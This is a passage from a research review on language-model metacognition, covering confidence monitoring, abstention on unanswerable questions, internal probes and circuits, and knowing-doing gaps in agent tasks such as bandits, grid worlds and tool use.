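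The two tests also disagree in the other direction. Gemma 3 12B withdrew 55% of its wrong answers in the battery and 29% of its right ones, yet its confidence ratings on MMLU were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.505). Across the 20 models that took both tests, performance on one did not predict performance on the other (rank correlation 0.00). A model's confidence on one set of questions, measured in one format, therefore cannot be used to judge how well it monitors its answers on another.

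Cacioli anticipates a more basic objection: KEEP and WITHDRAW are trained decision rules, not reports of anything the model has detected about itself. Cacioli accepts that the choices are the output of a policy and argues only that some models' choices carry information about which answers are right, while others' do not. That is enough for someone who wants to filter a model's answers, but it does not show whether a failure is one of monitoring or of control.

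Two other papers do measure monitoring separately, though neither quite fills the gap. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a system that asks a model how confident it is before it tries to solve a problem and again after each attempt. An outside program then decides whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts. Since the program supplies the control, the design can show how useful the model's judgements are, but not how the model would have acted on them itself.

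*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores abstaining and hedging as control, and the match between expressed confidence and correctness as monitoring. But it scores monitoring only on answers the model gave without qualification, which excludes those it withheld. Testing whether doubt leads a model to withhold answers requires a measure of doubt for both the answers it gives and those it withholds. Researchers can also look for doubt in a model's internal activity, as they have for unanswerable questions.

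### Asking for help in advance

On the battery's other 72 questions, the model chooses how to respond before it gives an answer. It can answer directly, for full credit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. It can also ask for a hint, which halves the credit, or decline, which earns a guaranteed quarter of the credit. One question, for example, asks for the chemical formula of water.

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each answered 71 of the 72 questions directly. Both had withdrawn answers selectively on questions outside this set, so Cacioli describes them as monitoring but not regulating. Haiku answered 61 directly and asked for a hint on ten, and Cacioli counts it as both monitoring and regulating.

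Whether a model should ask for a hint depends on its chance of being right without one, *p*, and with one, *q*. Answering directly earns *p* on average, taking a hint earns *q*/2, and declining earns 1/4. Since *q* cannot be more than 1, a hint earns at most 1/2 on average, so answering directly is best whenever *p* is above 1/2. It can also be best when *p* is lower. For example, if a hint would raise the chance of being right from 40% to 70%, taking it earns 0.35 on average, less than the 0.40 from answering directly. Declining is best only when *p* is below 1/4 and *q* is below 1/2.

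An accurate model that almost never asks for help may therefore be regulating well. Sonnet scored 0.910 out of 1 on these questions. If it had asked for hints only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and every hint had led to a right answer, its score would have risen by at most 0.045. Haiku, which asked for more help, scored 0.803. The true scores are probably higher, because the grading program compared strings of characters and marked some right answers wrong over differences in notation. It recorded 168 errors across all the models. One regrade found that 83 of these were right answers, and a stricter one found 73.

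Sonnet could still have decided poorly on a few questions. Checking this would require knowing its chance of success on each question, with and without a hint, and having some evidence that it could have estimated those chances beforehand.

Some models do seem to have chosen badly. R1 declined almost every question and scored 0.253, although it got nearly 99% of the two-choice questions right. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 0.115, less than half of what it would have earned by declining every question, though the faulty grading may have lowered its score. Gemma 3 27B answered only 36% of the questions directly, and Cacioli cites it as a model that regulates without monitoring well. But Cacioli also notes that a model may ask for hints or decline out of general caution, without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

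Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the rate of answering directly was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). If anything, models that withdrew more selectively asked for help slightly less, but the interval also allows for no relationship, a fairly strong one, or a modest one in the opposite direction. Cacioli accepts that the correlation does not establish independence and relies mainly on individual models such as Sonnet, whose behaviour the payoffs can explain. A more precise correlation would not help much, because the rate of answering directly measures how often a model seeks help rather than how well it judges when to seek it.

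### Delegating to a teammate

Models learn from human writing that includes many descriptions of doubt, so a model may produce a convincing statement of uncertainty that isn't based on its own state. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids relying on such statements by drawing on experiments in which animals can skip trials they find hard.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a record of 50 questions that it and an imaginary teammate have supposedly answered, with feedback on the teammate's answers. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. To maximize the team's correct answers, the model should delegate the questions it is less likely than the teammate to get right. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on scientific reasoning and factual questions, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

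A model could decide whether to answer based on signs that a question is hard for anyone, such as its length or topic, rather than on its own doubt. Ackerman therefore removed the effect of these features statistically before comparing each model's decisions to answer with its success on an earlier baseline test of the same questions. The largest remaining correlation across all the models and question sets was 0.3.

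Like the withdraw delta, this figure would be low even if a model faithfully followed a poor confidence signal. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers in the baseline test. High entropy indicates uncertainty, whether or not the answer was right. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

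The entropy result is better evidence of coupling than anything in the battery, because Ackerman recorded the sign of doubt separately from the decision. The evidence is still indirect, since a model has no direct access to its final token probabilities while deciding and must be using some earlier signal related to them. That signal may also have changed between the test and the game, as the models changed nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give.

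Most models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models rarely delegated even when their teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models in particular were biased towards answering, and Ackerman suspects their training caused this. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this bias is a low criterion, which does not necessarily mean weak coupling.

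Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on these. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy on the baseline test.

Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were. In most comparisons, their stated confidence followed general signs of difficulty more closely than their decisions in the game did, and followed their own earlier uncertainty less closely. A test that compares stated confidence with decisions could therefore find only a weak link between the two in a model whose decisions follow a better signal than its stated confidence does.

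Ackerman also varied the form of the decision. In one version there was no teammate, and models could either pass on a question or risk a point to win a point. The results were broadly similar, but decisions to pass depended more on how hard the question would be for people in general. In another version, the model first gave only its decision, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. This tested whether the link with entropy arose only because possible answers competed with the option to delegate for the model's next token. The link weakened but generally remained.

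### Answering again without seeing the first answer

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It does not see the earlier answer, and the feedback is sometimes false. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. The game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, not whether it can tell how likely that answer is to be right.

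Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 points out of a possible 80. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

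A model could score above zero by guessing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible or by making its choices more erratic. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy in the 12 models (counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately) whose token probabilities were available. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase that none of these strategies could explain. OpenAI's models thus predicted their own answers well but were reluctant to delegate, which suggests that the two games test different abilities.

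Models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. Ackerman thinks people would behave differently, since someone who is sure what she said before should find that answer easy to avoid. But a model that is confident in its answer may have reason to distrust the feedback. If it keeps its answer for that reason, it is disobeying the instructions, but this doesn't show that it lacks self-knowledge.

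### Betting on an answer

Neither Ackerman's study nor the battery included human participants. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave the same seven tasks to 12 models and 460 people. The tasks test whether participants notice uncertainty, act on it (by abstaining, switching strategy or correcting an error) and learn from feedback. Accuracy again did not predict metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models gave usable signals of how likely they were to be right but did not act on them appropriately. Only one model combined good calibration with rational betting.

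People also had gaps between monitoring and control, but they were loss-averse, giving more weight to possible losses than to equal gains, whereas the models were overconfident. People clearly outperformed the models only in noticing when a question needed clarification.

Loss aversion and overconfidence can both lead to poor betting decisions even when confidence guides action. Suppose a bet wins or loses one point. A woman who is 60% sure of her answer, and has a 60% chance of being right, gives up an average of 0.2 points by refusing the bet. Her monitoring is accurate, but her criterion for betting is too high for the stakes. A model that is 90% sure but has only a 40% chance of being right loses an average of 0.2 points by accepting. It acts on its confidence, but that confidence is poorly calibrated.

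Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation if the models' confidence was well calibrated on the same answers they bet on. It is unclear whether it was, because Petrova and colleagues have so far published only a summary, without figures for the separate tasks.

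## Unanswerable questions: signals inside the model and the decision to answer

A maths problem asks for the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 but never defines the operation ⊗. Reasoning can't produce the answer without that definition, so a model should point out that it is missing and stop. Some models instead make up a definition and give a number.

Researchers cannot tell from withdrawal benchmarks whether such a model has no internal sign that something is missing, or has one and fails to use it. They can look for the sign directly in open models, because anyone can record those models' internal activity. This is a little like inferring a patient's awareness of her paralysis from how she grips a tray, except that a signal inside a model might have no effect on its behaviour.

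### What a probe can show

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build one for unanswerable questions, they run the model on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, record the activations at one layer, and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information about answerability.

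The model may still make no use of that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe and the model are separate systems, so a successful probe shows only a correlation. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects altered the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

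To find out which internal signals a model uses, researchers therefore have to remove, replace or strengthen some of its activity and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares two kinds of feature in a model that judges factual statements. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the model's answers much more than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

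A probe can also succeed by relying on a question's wording. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes on five models using SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions include many philosophical ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the words of each question reached 0.87.

Information about a question is present if a probe can recover it, reportable if the model's statements reflect it when someone asks, and used if changing it changes what the model does. A claim that a model "knows" a question is unanswerable could mean any of these.

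### Maths problems with something missing

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five reasoning models on maths problems with a flaw, such as a deleted fact or an impossible condition. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The weakest was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. On one set of flawed problems, it correctly abstained only 16.9% of the time and made up an answer 27.8% of the time. Most often, in the other 55.3% of cases, it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit.

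Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models had recognised the flaw in problems they went on to fail. They interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have kept reasoning until it reached the limit, it could say "I don't know" when interrupted. However, a problem apparently counted if the model abstained at any interruption, and longer attempts gave it more chances to do so. The models could also usually explain what was wrong, but the researchers had asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

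For most models, a probe could also classify problems as answerable or unanswerable with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. But by then the model may have already written that information is missing, so the probe may partly be detecting the effects of that remark.

"Err knowingly" is also too strong because the signal was weaker when the models failed than when they abstained. When interrupted, they answered "I don't know" less often, and with less confidence, on problems they went on to fail. This is what one would expect if a model abstains only when the signal is strong enough.

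Liu and colleagues then used a program that applied the probe after each stretch of reasoning. If the probe indicated that the problem was probably unanswerable, the program inserted a strict instruction not to guess and could end the reasoning early. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%.

Much of the effect came from the instruction, since abstention reached only 26.1% without it. The probe was helpful but not essential. A program that just prompted the model for an interim answer, and intervened when that answer was "I don't know", reached 53.1% abstention. In both versions an outside program supplied the control, much as reminders did for people who had neglected a rule they knew.

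*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recognise, unprompted, that a problem lacks information. Another model checked their written reasoning for any sign of this recognition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised that information was missing in 45.3% of the incomplete problems but abstained on 18.6%. A larger Qwen model recognised it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both therefore abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had recognised that information was missing.

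This is good evidence of a gap between monitoring and control, because the models had written down the reason to stop. But the gap was easy to narrow. When prompted to check first for missing information and state it, the models abstained in over 90% of the cases where they noticed some was missing. Without that instruction, they may have taken the task to require an answer regardless. Training them to judge whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it raised the abstention rate in such cases to over 99%, but the first model's share of correct answers on complete problems fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

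### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the decision. Before a model generates a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers divided the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the rest, which count as committing to an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

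Δ(*x*) = highest commitment score − highest abstention score.

If the margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, for example, a small Qwen model had a margin of +3.25 and answered. The sign of the margin matched whether models answered in their full responses 97.6% of the time.

The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable question: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 (range 0.64 to 0.91). Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

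Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. But the margin is a noisy signal, with an AUROC of 0.81. If its values for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that balances the two kinds of error would still misclassify about 27% of each kind of question. The models also wrongly abstained on 32% of the answerable questions, so their problem was not simply answering too often.

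To find the components responsible, the researchers attached a gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. Each gate could let through all, some or none of its component's output. They trained the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. Most gates opened in the first run and closed in the second. The components whose gates didn't follow this pattern, typically about 5% of the total, make up the "circuit".

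A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Commitment-promoting components tend to act in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a commitment to answer, which later abstention signals are often too weak to reverse.

Altering the components changed the models' decisions, so the circuit influences those decisions as well as carrying information that a probe can read. Moderately strengthening the components that promote abstention cut wrongly answered questions from 30% to 20% but raised wrongly refused questions from 32% to 42%. The change seems to have made the models' criterion for answering stricter, rather than helping them make better use of a signal about which questions are unanswerable.

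Removing components supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the abstention-promoting components, models answered more often, but the margin's AUROC fell by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of components at random. The information about answerability therefore seems to lie mainly in components that promote answering, rather than in a warning signal that the rest of the model overrides. These components may promote answering less strongly when a question has no answer.

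The best evidence that the models leave some information unused comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A better cut-off could explain some of this gain, but not the rise in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. Some information in the components is therefore lost when the model adds their contributions together.

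In other cases, the cut-off explains most of the failure. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO already separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. That difference was lower for invalid conclusions, but always high enough to produce a YES. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well.

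A similar cut-off could explain part of the gap in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). A probe separated dangerous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The study describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, although AUROC and detection rate are different measures. A model with an excellent signal will still miss most dangerous cases if its cut-off for giving a warning is too high.

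### Confidence that changes decisions

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence at all, whereas the studies above looked for signals that models fail to use. Its four-phase experiment used 1,000 difficult factual questions, each answerable and with four options.

In the first phase, which resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's forced round, the models had to answer. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its success rate on other questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

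In the second phase, the models could abstain. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so on 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a threshold model in which the chance of abstaining is

*P*(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*T* − *C*)/*τ*)),

where *C* is confidence in the first phase, *T* is the threshold and *τ* is how gradual the change is around it. They also allowed for the difficulty of the question. For GPT-4o, *T* was about 77% and *τ* about 20 points. It would therefore abstain about 73% of the time when its confidence was 57%, and still about 27% of the time when its confidence was 97%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

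But GPT-4o did not follow its confidence closely. It withheld more than half of its answers, yet the share that were correct rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90), so withholding the least confident answers first would have made at least 80% of the rest correct. Koriat and Goldsmith's students followed their confidence much more consistently.

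The third phase tested whether internal confidence signals causally affect abstention in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers averaged the model's activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and used the difference as a "confidence direction". They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

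This is strong evidence that the direction affects the decision, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in an answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a leaning towards abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

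In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, as expected if models can adjust their criterion. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

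Verbal confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models it helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Something that affects the confidence the models report therefore also affects whether they abstain, including when it is misleading.

Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about both measures of confidence, but they predicted whether the answer would be right only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). So many of its poor decisions probably came from poor information rather than a failure to use good information.

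Reports of confidence also seem to draw on an evaluation that the model has already made. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues took activations from the position just after one answer and inserted them after another. When the model had low confidence in the first answer, it reported less confidence in the second, although the question and answer had not changed. The model therefore uses information at that position to report its confidence, but this does not by itself show that the information guides abstention.

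### Doubt inserted from outside

A model that decides whether to abstain makes a single decision about an answer, but when it reasons through a problem, it also has to detect its mistakes along the way. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve maths problems in steps. After each step, the models rated their confidence in that step and in all the steps so far. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first error in each solution without seeing these ratings.

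The ratings barely distinguished on-track steps from off-track ones. At the first error, the models' average confidence that they were on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Later steps are more likely to be off track, so Theron compared only steps at the same position, which gave an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561.

Theron next cut off solutions just after the first error, replaced both ratings and let the model continue. In every model, changing the ratings from 95% to 10% raised the share of solutions that reached the right answer. The share rose from 4.7% to 8.4% in Mistral, the least responsive model, and from 2.0% to 24.5% in Phi-4, the most responsive. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps when confidence was below 50% raised Phi-4's share to 38.5%.

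The low ratings also did harm, because the models responded to them even when the solution so far was correct. When Theron inserted them into such solutions, the share that ended correctly fell from 81.8% to 68.8% in Llama and, with the instruction to re-examine, from 76.2% to 53.4%.

The harm from low ratings on correct steps limits how useful an outside error detector could be. Without the extra instruction, a low rating raises Llama's success by 10.2 points after an error and lowers it by 13.0 points after a correct step. A detector therefore helps on balance only if more than 56% of the steps it marks are wrong (13.0/(10.2 + 13.0)).

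These models seem to have the opposite problem from a model that detects a missing fact and answers anyway. Their reports do not reflect their errors, but they change what they do next when doubt appears in the text. However, a low rating may work more like a hint from someone else than like the model's own judgement. The models may also have had information about their errors that the ratings did not reflect. Theron did not examine token probabilities or internal activity, and suggests two other explanations: the models may be unable to recognise the errors at all, or generating a step may commit them to treating it as sound.

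### Whether the findings conflict

The studies used different models and tasks, and most of them tested only part of the path from information to action.

| Study | Models and task | Present | Reportable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five reasoning models on flawed maths problems | Yes | Often, when interrupted | Too little |
| Gu and colleagues | Two reasoning models on incomplete problems | Yes | In about half of cases | In about 40% of the cases where it was reported |
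| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten models on unanswerable questions | Yes | Not tested | Partly |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four models on hard but answerable questions | Yes | Partly | Yes, but loosely |
| Theron | Four models on their own errors in maths | Not tested | Hardly at all | Only doubt from outside tested |

"Signal present but unused" best fits the reasoning models on incomplete problems, while working coupling best fits GPT-4o and Gemma on factual questions. These findings need not conflict, because Wagner found that doubt about an answer and recognition that a question has no answer are largely separate signals. On SelfAware, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A model could therefore withhold low-confidence answers and still respond fluently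 to a question based on a false assumption.

Wagner also tested real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. Wording was less predictive here, with an AUROC of 0.59. Token probabilities were close to chance, and asking the models directly whether the assumption was sound reached 0.67 at best. Probes of their internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.78. This suggests that models have some information about natural questions that they do not report, but much less than the near-perfect probes on SelfAware suggest. Telling a model to check for false assumptions did not help much, because it challenged sound assumptions about as readily as false ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only on questions flagged by a probe, the share of justified challenges tripled.

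The instructions also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and they excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their result therefore applies to models that abstain more often. A model that almost never abstains may have an extreme criterion for abstaining or no link between confidence and abstention, and excluding the model left these two explanations untested.

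Most of these models are small or old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Without a measure of the models' internal activity, nobody can tell whether they failed to notice that no right answer was available or noticed and chose an option anyway.

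## Agents that judge correctly and choose otherwise

It is easier to tell what a model has noticed if it writes down its judgement just before it acts. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model do this in a game where a formula gives the best move. A model that works out the best move and then makes a different one shows a knowing-doing gap, like frontal patients who state a rule and then break it.

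### Calculating one move and making another

In a multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines, a player chooses repeatedly among several "arms". Each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player does not know. In this version the arms are coloured buttons, and the player has 50 turns to collect as much reward as possible. She has to divide her turns between the button that has given the best rewards so far and buttons she knows little about.

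The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, gives each button a bonus for being unfamiliar. In a simple form that Schmied and colleagues use, a button's value is its average reward so far plus √(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it. The player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the highest value.

Suppose red has averaged 0.60 over nine presses and green 0.50 over four, and the player has not yet tried blue. The rule tells her to press blue. If blue pays −0.20, the values are now:

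- red: 0.60 + √(1/9) = 0.93
- green: 0.50 + √(1/4) = 1.00
- blue: −0.20 + √(1/1) = 0.80

She should press green next, although red has the higher average.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them in 64 games. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest value to the correct button. They called an action optimal if the chosen button had the highest value of all, and greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons the model had already tried.

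The model usually got the calculation right. Its rationales were correct 87% of the time according to the main text and 89% according to the appendix. The breakdown in the conference version (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) adds up to 90%. In that breakdown, after a correct rationale, the model chose the greedy action about 64% of the time and the optimal action only about 24%.

By these definitions, the greedy and optimal actions can differ only while some button is untried, so most of the failures are failures to press a new button. A model that never tries one of ten buttons can fail this way repeatedly. The 64% may therefore reflect a persistent tendency to avoid untried buttons more than a general inability to follow its own calculations.

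Other results support this reading. In games with ten buttons, the model tried only 6.5 of them on average and rarely tried a new one after the first ten turns. When every button was pressed once at the start of the game, the model did almost as well as the UCB rule.

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma 2 models on their own written reasoning using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. Both models collected more reward after training, and the 2-billion-parameter model also tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. This is only indirect evidence that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, because the comparison of rationales with actions used the 27-billion-parameter model.

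Training a model to imitate records of UCB play made it perform nearly as well as UCB itself, even when the records contained only actions and no calculations. A model can therefore learn to follow the rule without stating it. Training may also reduce exploration. *When Greedy Wins*, another study of models trained on bandits, reports an emergent bias towards exploiting familiar options.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

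In the bandit game, the model's knowledge appears in the text it writes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge inside a newer model, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The model moves through a small grid, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It sees the whole grid as text on every turn.

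The researchers used probes of the model's activations to estimate what it "believed" about its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible state. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not making the best move according to these estimates.

Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and nothing from B, so it is worth 1.6 on average, while moving right is worth 1 from either cell. An agent that moves right has a belief-action gap of 0.6.

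When Okcu and colleagues made the model choose before reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467. When the model reasoned first, the gap averaged 0.268, although the probes became worse at locating the agent. Reasoning therefore seemed to bring the model's moves into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

These figures depend on unreliable estimates of value. The inferred values predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it on states held out from the fitting, where random guessing among four directions would get 25%. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so a gap of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in both.

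Asking the model about the grid provides simpler evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction when it had to move. Okcu and colleagues offer these cases only as illustrations. The model also generates its reasoning with some randomness, so it might have avoided the wall on another run.

A larger set of results comes from interrupting the model's reasoning to ask which move it currently preferred and to ask for six facts about the state. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer about the state became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases. The model therefore seldom changed moves because it had corrected a fact. In 161 cases it switched from a good move to a worse one, and in 66 of these it had all six facts right throughout. It got at least one fact wrong in the other 95, so misreading the grid may explain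 many of the bad switches.

The model's written text strongly affected its choice, as it did when Theron inserted low confidence ratings into solutions. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its move in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its original move a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of all cases. Adding an activation pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern.

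### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

An agent may also choose badly because it does not know what the facts imply. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. For comparison, it included GPT-6.1, a recent OpenAI model that reasons first. The 19,663 test situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. In each one, the systems chose the next action and separately answered questions about the facts, such as whether the last action worked or what the agent was carrying. The paper calls these questions "factual probes", though they are not classifiers.

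For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A high share is to be expected because these systems seldom got a fact wrong. GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly in 94% of situations, so if misreading made no difference, about 94% of its wrong actions would have occurred in those situations. The actual share was 85%. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly about 30% of the time when it had misread a fact, roughly three times the 10.5% rate when it had every fact right, but misreading was too rare to account for most of its wrong actions.

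Li, Krishnan and Padman used the simulators to work out the consequences of each action marked wrong, and found that many were as good as the listed answer. This was true of 34% of the actions marked wrong after a correct reading by GPT-6.1 in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in a third. In customer service, the model sometimes replied to the user when the listed answer was to go ahead with a change, and the benchmark marked this caution as an error.

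To find the causes of the real errors, the researchers built 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct answer. Each has a numbered list of four rules and a default action. The system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take the default action if none does. A history of events shows which conditions hold and also includes some irrelevant facts.

JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, answered the questions about the conditions almost perfectly, and it always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts. When it had to work from the history, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%, while adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but had trouble doing both at once. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later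 one whose condition also held.

Clef, a system from Cloudflare, was distracted mainly by facts that no rule mentioned. Removing those facts from the history raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%. Li, Krishnan and Padman call this "capture", a term also used when the surroundings of patients with frontal lobe damage prompt them to take the wrong action.

GPT-6.1 did better, with 93% correct from the history, and its errors had a different cause. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had answered at least one question about the conditions wrongly. At least in this test, most of its errors seem to come from misreading the situation rather than from failing to act on a correct reading.

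JEV had another problem in one household simulator, where it often did not know the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. Telling it the sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while supplying the relevant facts raised it by only 5. When asked for the sub-goal, JEV named the right one only 67% of the time. When it named the wrong one, it did not know the plan, so its wrong actions in those cases are not evidence of a knowing-doing gap.

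### Deciding whether to use a tool

Agents also have to know when they need tools. One that can search the web or query a database should do so when it cannot answer unaided, but need not look up the capital of France. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated need for tools with their actual tool use. It introduces a method called KAPRO and a dataset called KAware. Of the dataset's 1,076 tasks, 310 depend on tools throughout, 398 need no tools (many involve translating or summarising), and 368 combine parts that need tools with parts that do not.

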